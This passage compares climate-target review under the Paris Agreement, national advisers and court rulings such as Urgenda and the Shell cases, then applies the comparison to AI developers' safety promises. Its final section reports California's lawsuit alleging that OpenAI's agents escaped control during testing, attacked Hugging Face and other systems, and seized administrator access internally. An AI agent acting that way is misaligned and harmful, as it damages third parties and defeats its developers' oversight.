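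After the team has reported, other governments can question the UK in writing through an online platform and then in person at a public session. Their questions are again limited to the implementation and achievement of the NDC and to financial support for other countries. If Fiji asked why the UK had not promised 90%, the UK could reply that the question was out of scope. The secretariat would still publish the exchange, so refusing to answer might cause a government some embarrassment.

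The last process is the global stocktake under Article 14, in which states assess their progress every five years. They completed the first in 2023, and National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that the next is due in 2028. The stocktake is the only one of the four processes that measures pledges against the agreement's temperature goals, but under decision 19/CMA.1 states consider information "at a collective level". They can find that all the NDCs together fall short, but not how much of the shortfall belongs to the UK. The UK must let the result inform its next NDC, but it decides how.

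If British emissions in 2035 were only 70% below their 1990 level, the review team could report that the UK had not achieved its NDC. The committee could not fine the UK, suspend it from a market or deduct anything from its next target. It may examine serious and persistent faults in a state's reports, but only if the state consents.

### Outside bodies that judge the targets

The ban on judging adequacy applies to the treaty's own review teams. UN agencies, research groups and national advisers can still say that a target is too weak, and courts have begun to rule on some targets.

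The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this for the whole world in its annual Emissions Gap Report. Its researchers estimate future emissions under current policies and under states' pledges, then calculate the gap between each estimate and low-cost pathways that would meet the Paris temperature goals. Governments do not have to act on the report, but decision 19/CMA.1 lists reports from UN agencies among the inputs to the stocktake, so the report's findings can reach the negotiations.

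One criticism of the report is that its figures can improve without any government doing more. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes a recent case in which the gap between states' pledges and their actual policies seemed to have narrowed, largely because UNEP had stopped counting the US pledge after the country left the Paris Agreement. UNEP's defence is that it discloses such effects. It explained this one in the report, and had warned in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that some of the previous year's progress came from changes in method.

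Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organisations, comes much closer to the judgement that the treaty forbids. It rates about 40 governments on a five-step scale from "critically insufficient" to compatible with the 1.5°C goal, based on their policies, their targets and, for richer countries, the finance they give to others. It compares each target with what models suggest the country could do at low cost within its borders, and with the country's fair share of the global effort. For the fair share, it collects estimates from many studies and arranges them from least to most demanding. It then calculates how much the world would warm if every government chose a target at a similarly strict point in its own range.

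No government has to respond to the tracker's ratings, so their influence depends on journalists, campaigners and other governments using them. Critics object that a fair share cannot be a purely scientific finding. A study that divides emissions equally per person will assign the United States smaller emissions cuts than one that also counts past emissions, so the choice of studies affects the rating. The tracker therefore uses a range of studies instead of choosing one principle, and it publishes its method. It also shows the two benchmarks separately, so a reader who rejects its view of fairness can still use the comparison with domestic pathways. But someone still has to decide which studies to include in the range.

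Climate Action Tracker has also had to change its standard because governments acted too slowly. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) replaced "Paris-compatible" pathways with "Paris-aligned" ones, in which warming peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s and falls below 1.5°C by 2100. The new pathways accept a higher peak but are no easier to follow, because emissions would have to fall by around 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year after that. A reviewer who insists on a standard nobody can still meet will be of little use to a government planning its next target, but one who keeps adjusting the standard may excuse delay.

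The UK's Climate Change Committee has a firmer position because Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008. It models how each part of the economy could cut emissions and at what cost, then advises the government on "carbon budgets", five-year legal limits on national emissions. If ministers set a budget at a different level than the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. They must also respond to its yearly progress report.

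The committee recommended the 81% target in October 2024, and the government announced it the following month. The committee also judges whether the government's plans are adequate, which the treaty's review team may not do. In July 2024, it judged that credible plans covered only a third of the emission cuts the UK needed to meet its 2030 target. Although the committee can only advise, the government has set the first six carbon budgets at the levels it recommended.

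Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative Party, promised in October 2025 to repeal the act, arguing that it had forced governments to make decisions that raised costs and weakened the economy. The committee's supporters reply that ministers propose each budget and Parliament votes on it, so elected politicians can reject the committee's advice if they explain why. The committee has estimated that reaching net zero would cost an average of about 0.2% of national income a year. The committee's authority still depends on the state it reviews, because a new majority in Parliament could abolish it.

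The best-known judge of companies' climate targets is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which several environmental and business organisations founded in 2015. A company submits a target, and the SBTi checks it against published criteria. Under its most widely used method, a company must cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by at least 4.2% of the starting level each year. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 would therefore need a target of no more than 58,000 tonnes for 2030. Companies with large emissions among their suppliers or customers must set targets for those emissions too.

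The initiative can refuse to approve a target, and companies value its approval because investors and customers recognise it. It can also embarrass companies that fail to follow through. In March 2024, it marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, as removed because the companies had not submitted suitable targets in time. The initiative therefore judges adequacy against a fixed standard and can certify targets, but it has no power over a company that never applies.

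Critics of the Science Based Targets initiative point out that it writes the standard and charges companies for approving their targets, so it could gain from being lenient. The initiative responded by moving its approval work into a subsidiary, which it still owns. A dispute in April 2024 made the criticism harder to dismiss. The board announced that companies could use carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, against emissions from their suppliers and customers. Staff protested that the board had bypassed the initiative's own scientific process. The board then said that the existing rules would stay in force until it had completed the normal procedure for changing them.

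### Whether the Paris system raised participation

Far more states make promises under the Paris Agreement than under the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of fewer than 40 countries. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted national climate pledges (NDCs) in the latest round, or about 84% of the 194 parties that remained after the United States left. The count of 163 comes from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which negotiators prepared for that month's COP31 climate conference but never adopted.

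Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) reports that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their NDCs. By November 2025, 113 parties had submitted NDCs, covering about 69% of 2019 emissions, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). Another 50 followed over the next year. The Article 15 committee may have helped by contacting late parties, but some governments may also have hurried to finish theirs before the next big conference.

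The ban on adequacy review plausibly made it easier for states to join. Several large countries had fought even a mild form of such a review in 2014, and some might have stayed out of a treaty that included one. But Paris, unlike Kyoto, also lets states set their own targets and has no penalties, and either change could have mattered more. Lenient terms also don't guarantee that a state will stay. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, although no body under the treaty could have judged whether its NDC was adequate or punished the country for missing its target.

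### Whether it raised ambition

The pledges do imply lower emissions than experts expected before Paris. GreenTech Lead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035* reports the UN's comparison from November 2025. Earlier projections had emissions rising by 20–48% by 2035, whereas the NDCs implied a fall of about 12% from the 2019 level. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but the old projections do not show what would have happened without it. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars have also become much cheaper, and governments would have adopted some of them anyway.

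Two UN assessments from October 2026 give a less favourable picture of the latest round.

| Assessment | Cut by 2035 if states keep their pledges | Cut needed by 2035 | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC synthesis of NDCs | 6%, or 9% if states also meet their conditional targets | 60% for 1.5°C, 37% for 2°C | 2019 |
| UNEP Emissions Gap Report | 11–15% | 45% for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C still possible | 2025 |

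The UNFCCC figures come from The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) and the UNEP figures from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The percentages are not directly comparable because the two assessments start from different years and use different methods. In both, however, the pledges deliver at most a third of the cut needed to return to 1.5°C.

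The UNFCCC's estimate of how much current pledges will cut emissions by 2035 has fallen to 6% since 2025. This does not mean that governments halved their promises, because the two estimates cover different pledges. The earlier one still included the United States, and analysts had to guess at many pledges that had not yet arrived. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that the new one is based on 127 NDCs representing 154 parties.

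Climate Action Tracker gave the clearest assessment of the round as a whole. It projected warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier, and concluded that they had "failed to meaningfully improve the outlook". UNEP also projected 2.6°C, but its report uses data from the tracker's 2025 update, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

The stocktake was supposed to make each round of pledges more ambitious. Umweltbundesamt's *GST in NDCs* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, calls it a cornerstone of the agreement's "ratchet mechanism". At the first stocktake, governments called on one another to triple renewable energy capacity and move away from fossil fuels. But Carbon Brief found that only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for moving away from fossil fuels. The unadopted Antalya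 text, however, referred to "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes. Both descriptions can be true because a government can adopt the renewable energy goal and ignore the one on fossil fuels.

Poor compliance explains only part of the shortfall. G20 members, which produce most of the world's emissions, were collectively off track even for their 2030 targets, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. But UNEP's 2026 projections put warming at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if states fully carried out their NDCs, so perfect compliance would avoid only about 0.2°C. The other 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal would remain because states have not promised deeper cuts, and the treaty's reviewers may not judge what states promise. Net-zero targets for later decades would lower projected warming to about 2.1°C if governments kept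 them.

This does not prove that adequacy review would have led to stronger targets. Climate Action Tracker has published harsh ratings for years, and many governments have ignored them. Governments might take a treaty body's ratings more seriously because they would have agreed to its standard in advance, but nobody has tried this. The British experience is somewhat encouraging, but it comes from one country whose main parties supported the Climate Change Act for most of its history.

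Governments can still write stricter rules for NDCs without letting anyone grade them. The COP31 agenda included an item on the features of NDCs, but governments could not reach consensus and the item moved automatically to the next session, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). The conference's main political decision also collapsed after the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a text that did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that the failure has increased calls to reform consensus decision-making, which gives the states with the weakest targets a say over any stricter rule.

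## How courts came to judge climate targets

The Paris Agreement bars its own reviewers from judging national targets, but courts can still judge them. Since 2015, courts have ruled that several governments' climate targets were too low or incomplete. They relied on constitutions, human rights treaties and ordinary liability law. None of these specifies how fast emissions must fall, so the judges had to find a benchmark elsewhere and decide how much of the choice to leave to the government.

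### Urgenda and the 25% order

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, demanded that the Netherlands cut its emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020. It sued a year later and won in the district court in 2015 and the court of appeal in 2018, as Linklaters' *Climate Litigation* recounts. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%* (2019), both sides accepted that emissions had to fall quickly and eventually almost to zero, but disagreed about how fast. The government had an EU target of 20%.

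The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order on 20 December 2019. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to people's lives or homes must take suitable measures against it. The court held that this duty covers climate change, even though much of the harm lies decades away and threatens the whole population. The government argued that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's to make a difference. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own part, because otherwise any country could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

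The convention contains no emissions figures, so the court looked for standards that scientists and governments already widely accepted. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had reported that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to keep warming to about 2°C. Governments had repeated that range at successive climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% until 2011 and never properly explained why a lower figure had become acceptable. The court chose 25%, the bottom of the range.

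The range was for developed countries as a group, and the court still had to apply it to the Netherlands. The court saw no reason why the country, with its high emissions per person, should do less than the group's minimum.

The government also objected that the order intruded on what the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) calls the "political domain", and that Dutch courts may not order parliament to legislate. The court replied that the order required only a 25% cut in emissions and left ministers and parliament to choose the measures. The courts' role was to decide whether the state was acting within the law.

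### Germany's plans after 2030

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in March 2021. Luisa Neubauer, a climate activist, and other young people had challenged the country's 2019 climate act, which required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but said little about reductions after that. They argued that the act failed to protect them and would leave their generation to make most of the cuts.

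The court accepted the second argument. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so a country that uses up most of its remaining allowance early will later have to restrict its citizens' freedom severely. The constitution protects that future freedom too, and the legislature must spread the burden fairly over time.

To set a benchmark, the court started with the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, which parliament had written into the act. It then used an estimate from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the government. The council had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards if the world was to have a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C and the remaining emissions were shared equally per person. Under the act, Germany would emit nearly all of this by 2030.

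The court used the estimate to show that there was a problem but did not make it a legal limit. It considered the estimate too uncertain to prove the 55% target unconstitutional. It ordered parliament to say in more detail, by the end of 2022, how emissions would fall after 2030, and let parliament choose the figures.

### The European Court of Human Rights and its list

KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered its members' health, because older women are more likely than most people to die in heatwaves. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. The court allowed the association to sue but rejected the claims of four individual members, because they had not shown they were affected severely enough.

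The court usually leaves states some latitude in choosing their policies, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation. In this case it split that latitude in two. States have a narrow margin over whether to fight climate change and what aims to set, and a wide one over how to achieve them. In assessing a state's policy, the court asks whether the authorities have:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the years until then, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions
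- set intermediate targets and pathways that could in principle meet the national goal in time
- provided evidence that they have met those targets or are on the way to meeting them
- kept the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence
- acted in good time, and consistently, in making and carrying out laws and policies.

The court looks at a state's performance as a whole, so failing on one point does not automatically mean a violation. Switzerland failed on several points. It had no carbon budget or equivalent, its law left a gap for the years after 2024, and it had missed its own 2020 target. The court did not calculate what Switzerland's targets should have been or tell the country which measures to adopt.

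The list has a weakness similar to that of SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks, which mostly reward a framework for containing the right commitments. A state could publish a carbon budget far larger than its fair share and still appear to satisfy the first item. The court partly guarded against this by requiring the budget to be in line with states' wider climate commitments. It also criticised Switzerland for relying on a policy under which the country would emit more than an equal share per person. Later judges will have to decide how large a budget can be before it violates the convention.

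### Stringent due diligence at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued the broadest ruling on 23 July 2025. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) traces the case to a group of law students on a Pacific island in 2019. Vanuatu took up their idea, and the General Assembly asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change and what the legal consequences are if they break it. The judges were unanimous, which the American Society of International Law says had happened in only four earlier advisory opinions. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the court did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law.

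The court held that every state has a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. Customary law comes from the general practice of states, so the duty applies even to those that have left the Paris Agreement. The duty is one of due diligence, which means a state must use all the means at its disposal but does not break the law if those efforts fail.

How much effort is due depends on the risk. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. The court called the standard for climate change "stringent", because the science leaves no real doubt about the danger. It named several things to consider when judging a state's conduct:

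- whether its laws and policies are designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts, and whether it enforces them, including against private companies
- whether it has sought out the scientific evidence and used technologies that are readily available
- whether it has taken account of international standards, including non-binding ones
- what it can afford, since rich states must do more, though limited means do not excuse undue delay
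- whether it has acted on plausible signs of danger without waiting for certainty
- whether it has assessed the risks of major projects and, where appropriate, consulted other states.

The court added that whether a state has met the standard "should be determined objectively", so a government does not meet it just by sincerely believing that it has done enough.

### What the opinion requires of national targets

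Some states told the court that nationally determined contributions (NDCs) were "self-defined". Under the Paris Agreement, each NDC "will" reflect a state's "highest possible ambition". These states read that wording as mere encouragement, but the court read "will" as setting a standard. The agreement also requires states to explain and account for their NDCs, and the court said these rules "would be meaningless if the parties had unfettered discretion".

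The court concluded that states have only limited discretion over what their NDCs contain. Each state must do its utmost to make its NDC reflect its highest possible ambition. Each NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the court took to be 1.5°C because governments had agreed in later decisions to pursue that limit. All the NDCs together must be capable of achieving that goal. A state must also make its best efforts to carry out its NDC, using measures that could reasonably be expected to succeed.

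The requirement about all NDCs together is hard to apply to any one state. If the United Kingdom's NDC were strong and most others were weak, the total would fall short through no fault of the UK. The court said judges should look at each state's diligence, taking account of its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, but it gave no formula for combining these factors. A judge could confidently find a British promise to cut emissions by 1% inadequate, but would find it much harder to say whether the UK's actual promise of 81% by 2035 should have been 85%.

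The rules that bar the agreement's own bodies from judging NDCs do not entitle a state to promise as little as it likes, so the opinion does not contradict them, though it may seem to at first.

Some states had argued that the agreement's own procedures replaced the general law on what happens when a state breaks its obligations. The court found no sign that governments had meant the agreement's compliance committee to replace that law, because the committee cannot settle disputes, provide remedies or determine whether a state is responsible for a breach. In its view, states cannot present their efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny".

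This arguably undoes a bargain. Several large countries fought hard against any assessment of their pledges, and they might have negotiated differently had they expected judges to assess them. But governments did agree to the words "highest possible ambition", and the agreement allows states to settle disputes about its meaning in this court or by arbitration. Both routes require the consent of both states, however, and few have consented in advance. The opinion is therefore more likely to matter in national courts, where judges can use it to interpret their own law.

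### What followed in 2026

On 20 May 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution backing the opinion. Linklaters' *UN urges States to adopt ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion* gives the vote as 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among the states that voted against it. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* quotes the resolution welcoming the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". Like the opinion, the resolution is not binding, but states that voted for it will find it harder to claim later that the court got the law wrong.

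The resolution's sponsors had wanted a mechanism to register losses and claims for compensation. Other states rejected this, and the Secretary-General was asked only for a report on ways to advance compliance with the court's findings. Some governments have begun to work out what the opinion means for them. The Dutch government's *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 16 November, sets out the opinion's main points and their significance for the Netherlands.

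National courts have also continued to examine individual projects. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) analyses what the judgment requires of environmental impact assessments for fossil fuel projects and finds both advances and setbacks for accountable decision-making. A court can rule on this kind of case without deciding how far national emissions should fall, because it only has to determine whether officials properly examined a project's effects before approving it.

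### Milieudefensie's case against Shell

In 2019, the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the case that comes closest to a dispute over a company's own plan. The group argued that Shell's climate policy breached the duty of care that Dutch law imposes on everyone. This duty is unwritten, so judges decide what it requires in each case.

In 2021, the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuels, which make up most of the total, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce these. The court used human rights law and the UN's guidelines for businesses to interpret Shell's duty of care. It took the percentage from IPCC pathways in which global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% by 2030, and let Shell decide how to comply.

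The weakest part of the ruling was its use of a global average to set one company's target. An oil company might need to cut emissions faster than average because its product causes the problem, or more slowly if it sells gas that replaces coal.

The court of appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions and said that new investment in oil and gas could conflict with that duty, but it did not require a specific percentage cut. Shell already planned to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, so the court saw no imminent breach of duty over those emissions. It found too little scientific agreement on how much an individual company should cut its customers' emissions. Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026) reports that the court also accepted Shell's argument that selling less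 fuel would not necessarily lower global emissions if other suppliers met the demand.

Shell's argument differs from the Dutch government's losing argument in Urgenda. A small emitter's cuts still reduce the total a little, but a seller's cuts may achieve nothing if a rival makes the same sale. The strength of Shell's argument depends on how completely rivals would replace its sales, which is a question of evidence.

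Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that the court of appeal should have drawn a reasonable range from the differing scientific estimates and set Shell's target within it, as the judges did in Urgenda (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*). The group says that a duty without a number is too easy to evade. Shell told the court that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026).

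Cox's argument is strong if every credible estimate requires a larger cut than Shell plans. The court could then order the smallest of those cuts without deciding which estimate is right. But the point about rival suppliers would remain unanswered, and someone would still have to divide a range for the whole oil and gas sector among companies with different products.

The Supreme Court will consider only whether the court of appeal applied the law correctly and explained its findings properly. At the time of the hearing, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that an advisory opinion was due later in the year and a decision in early 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) gives a later timetable, with the opinion by early 2027 and the judgment in the second or third quarter. Until the court rules, Shell has a duty but no court-ordered figure.

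In April 2026, Milieudefensie started a second case against Shell, asking the court to stop the company from bringing new oil and gas fields into production and to require its emissions to fall from 2030 to 2050. A ban on new fields is easier to check than a percentage target for emissions cuts, but it would involve judges more in Shell's business decisions because it leaves the company less choice about how to comply.

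Courts elsewhere in Europe have reached different conclusions. In May 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruling in climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, did not accept that it had a role in setting such duties for companies, as Chambers reports. A month later, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*).

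### KLM's advertising

A court does not have to decide what percentage a climate target should be if the complaint concerns what a company has told the public. In March 2024, the Amsterdam district court ruled against the airline KLM in a case brought by the campaign group FossielVrij. The court examined 19 of the airline's statements, many from its "Fly Responsibly" campaign, and found 15 misleading under consumer law.

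Some of the claims were too vague, such as that KLM was moving towards a more sustainable future. In others, KLM exaggerated the effect of certain measures, suggesting that customers could offset a flight's impact by paying for tree planting or alternative fuels, which reduce the harm from flying only slightly. The court asked whether the claims would give an average consumer a false impression, so it did not need to decide how far an airline's emissions ought to fall.

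This made the ruling easier to justify but also limited it. The court said that a company that advertises its climate ambitions must be honest and specific. It did not order KLM to fly less or to warn passengers about the harm from flying. The ruling would not have applied to an airline that had no climate plan and made no claims about one.

### The case against letting judges decide

Benoit Mayer, a scholar of climate law, accepts that states have some legal duty to limit their emissions, but he objects that courts have no sound legal method for working out by how much. He argues that the IPCC range used in Urgenda came from models that relied on assumptions about how to share the effort between countries, and that the scientists who reported it did not present it as the Netherlands' legal obligation. In his view, the court made a choice about fairness when it adopted the range as a legal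 minimum, but presented that choice as science.

Mayer also doubts that human rights treaties can support deep emissions cuts. These treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, but people in the Netherlands receive only a tiny part of the global benefit of cutting Dutch emissions. If judges weighed only that part against the cost, they could require only very small cuts.

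One reply to the first objection is that judges often have to decide what vague duties require. No statute specifies how carefully a surgeon must operate, but courts still decide whether a surgeon was negligent, usually by looking at what the profession accepts. The court in Urgenda similarly relied on standards that governments had endorsed, chose the least demanding figure, and gave the state a chance to justify a lower one. This reply defends the 25% order fairly well, but it would give less support to a court asked to choose between two estimates of a fair share based on different principles, because states have never agreed on which principle to use.

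The reply to the second argument is that no state can protect its residents from climate change alone. Each depends on the others to cut emissions too, so a test that counted only the local benefit of each state's cuts would leave everyone unprotected. I find no flaw in Mayer's arithmetic, but it shows that the treaties are poorly suited to the problem. People can reasonably disagree about whether judges or governments should fix that.

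The separation of powers objection is that elected governments should make the trade-offs in climate policy between emissions, jobs, energy prices and public spending, because voters can remove a government that gets them wrong but cannot remove judges. Letting the government choose how to meet a target only partly answers this objection. When the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order to cut emissions, the deadline was a year away, which left the government few measures that could work in time.

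American courts have gone furthest in accepting the objection. In Juliana v. United States, 21 young people claimed in 2015 that the federal government's support for fossil fuels violated their constitutional rights. They asked for a court order requiring the government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions. In January 2020, a federal appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was harming the claimants, but held that courts had no power to order such a plan because they would have to supervise complex policy choices for many years. The same court ordered the dismissal of an amended version in 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

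The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, replied that American courts had supervised school desegregation for decades, and that the difficulty of a remedy was no reason to deny one. The Juliana plaintiffs also asked for much more than Urgenda did. The Dutch judges had a percentage and a date, so they could check whether the state had complied without having to approve a plan. IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules* contrasts the Dutch approach with an American doctrine that keeps courts out of "patently political" questions. The Juliana court formally ruled on whether it could remedy the harm, but similar concerns lay behind the ruling.

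European judges have disagreed about this too. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the majority wrote that courts cannot replace the work of parliaments and governments, but that democracy also requires majorities to respect the law. Judge Tim Eicke, the one dissenter on the main question, thought his colleagues had gone beyond what the convention allowed. He also feared that governments would spend time on litigation instead of cutting emissions.

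### Whether governments and companies obeyed

The Netherlands narrowly met the 25% target, and International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented. The government closed a coal power station early and adopted other measures, but the pandemic and a mild winter also lowered emissions in 2020, and emissions rose again the following year. The ruling probably contributed to the result, but it is hard to tell whether the state would have met the deadline without the pandemic.

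Germany responded faster than its court required. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court had not asked for a higher 2030 target, but parliament was also under pressure from an approaching election and a higher EU target. In 2024, parliament loosened the rules that held each ministry to yearly limits for its own sector.

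In June 2024, both chambers of Switzerland's parliament declared that the country had already done enough. The government took a similar view that August, citing a newly revised climate law. The Committee of Ministers, through which European governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, kept the case open and, in March 2025, asked Switzerland for more information, including how it had quantified its future emissions. The committee can keep requesting information and can criticise Switzerland publicly, but it cannot set the country's carbon budget.

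Nobody can say whether Shell would have met its 45% target, because the court of appeal overturned the order six years before the deadline. The order applied while Shell appealed, but in March 2024 the company weakened one of its own 2030 targets for emissions per unit of energy sold. According to Milieudefensie's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen, Shell acknowledged during the appeal that its total emissions would not be lower in 2030. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements when it lost, so the court did not order a correction.

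## Courts and AI developers' safety promises

No American statute assigns courts to approve AI developers' safety frameworks. Judges can still examine one, because general laws on misleading statements, carelessness and dangers to the public also apply to AI companies. Dutch courts came to examine the climate plans of Shell and KLM in much the same way. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first brought by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out.

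### Five routes into court

A deception claim is the simplest. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a company's statement is likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it or that the company meant to lie. The judge decides whether the statement is true. If the company said it follows its safety framework, the judge has to decide whether it complied, but not whether the framework is adequate. Alder, the invented developer with the weak framework, would not be liable for deception if it described that framework accurately.

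A developer might argue that its framework is a policy document, not an advertisement. Nike raised a similar defence when the activist Marc Kasky sued it over letters and press statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002, California's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that these statements were commercial speech, so false-advertising laws could apply. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether the statements were false. Courts excuse vague boasts, such as "safety is at the heart of our work", but a promise to monitor agents continuously is specific enough to test.

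The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unfair" practices, even if the company was honest about them. One test California courts use weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applies a similar federal rule. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC use that rule against the hotel group Wyndham, whose systems had been hacked three times. The FTC argued that Wyndham's privacy policy overstated its security. It also argued that the security itself was unfairly weak, a claim that required a judgement on whether the security was adequate.

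To win a negligence claim, someone who has suffered harm must show that the company owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A related claim, negligent undertaking, can turn a voluntary promise into a duty. A company that takes on the task of protecting others may be liable for doing it carelessly if its carelessness increased the danger or people relied on its protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside negligence and product liability.

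A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, a judge weighs the harm against the activity's social value, and so again has to consider adequacy. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond cases like factory fumes. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. A developer's hazardous testing is closer to factory fumes than to selling paint or opioids, since the harm comes from the developer's own operations rather than from a product it sold.

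The last route is to claim that a developer has broken a statute requiring it to follow its own framework, such as California's SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken that law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in" its compliance. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, so a court could have settled it without deciding whether the framework was strict enough.

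| Route | What the judge must decide | Who can sue in California |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Truthfulness, and compliance if the company said it follows its framework | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property |
| Unfair practices | Adequacy, often by weighing harm against usefulness | Public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property |
| Negligence | Adequacy, by the standard of reasonable care | People who suffered harm |
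| Public nuisance | Adequacy, by weighing harm against social value | Public authorities; private parties who suffered a special injury |
| Breach of SB 53 | Compliance, or the truth of statements about catastrophic risk | The Attorney General |

Even on the three legal routes that raise the question of adequacy, the judge examines what the company did, so a court could find OpenAI's testing unreasonable without saying which sentence of its framework should have been different.

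### What California alleges against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It centres on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and tested its models, although it had told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

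The state describes the attack as part of a pattern. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. In another incident, agents allegedly got administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

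### Broken policies and insufficient safeguards

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. A court would have to judge these two allegations separately.

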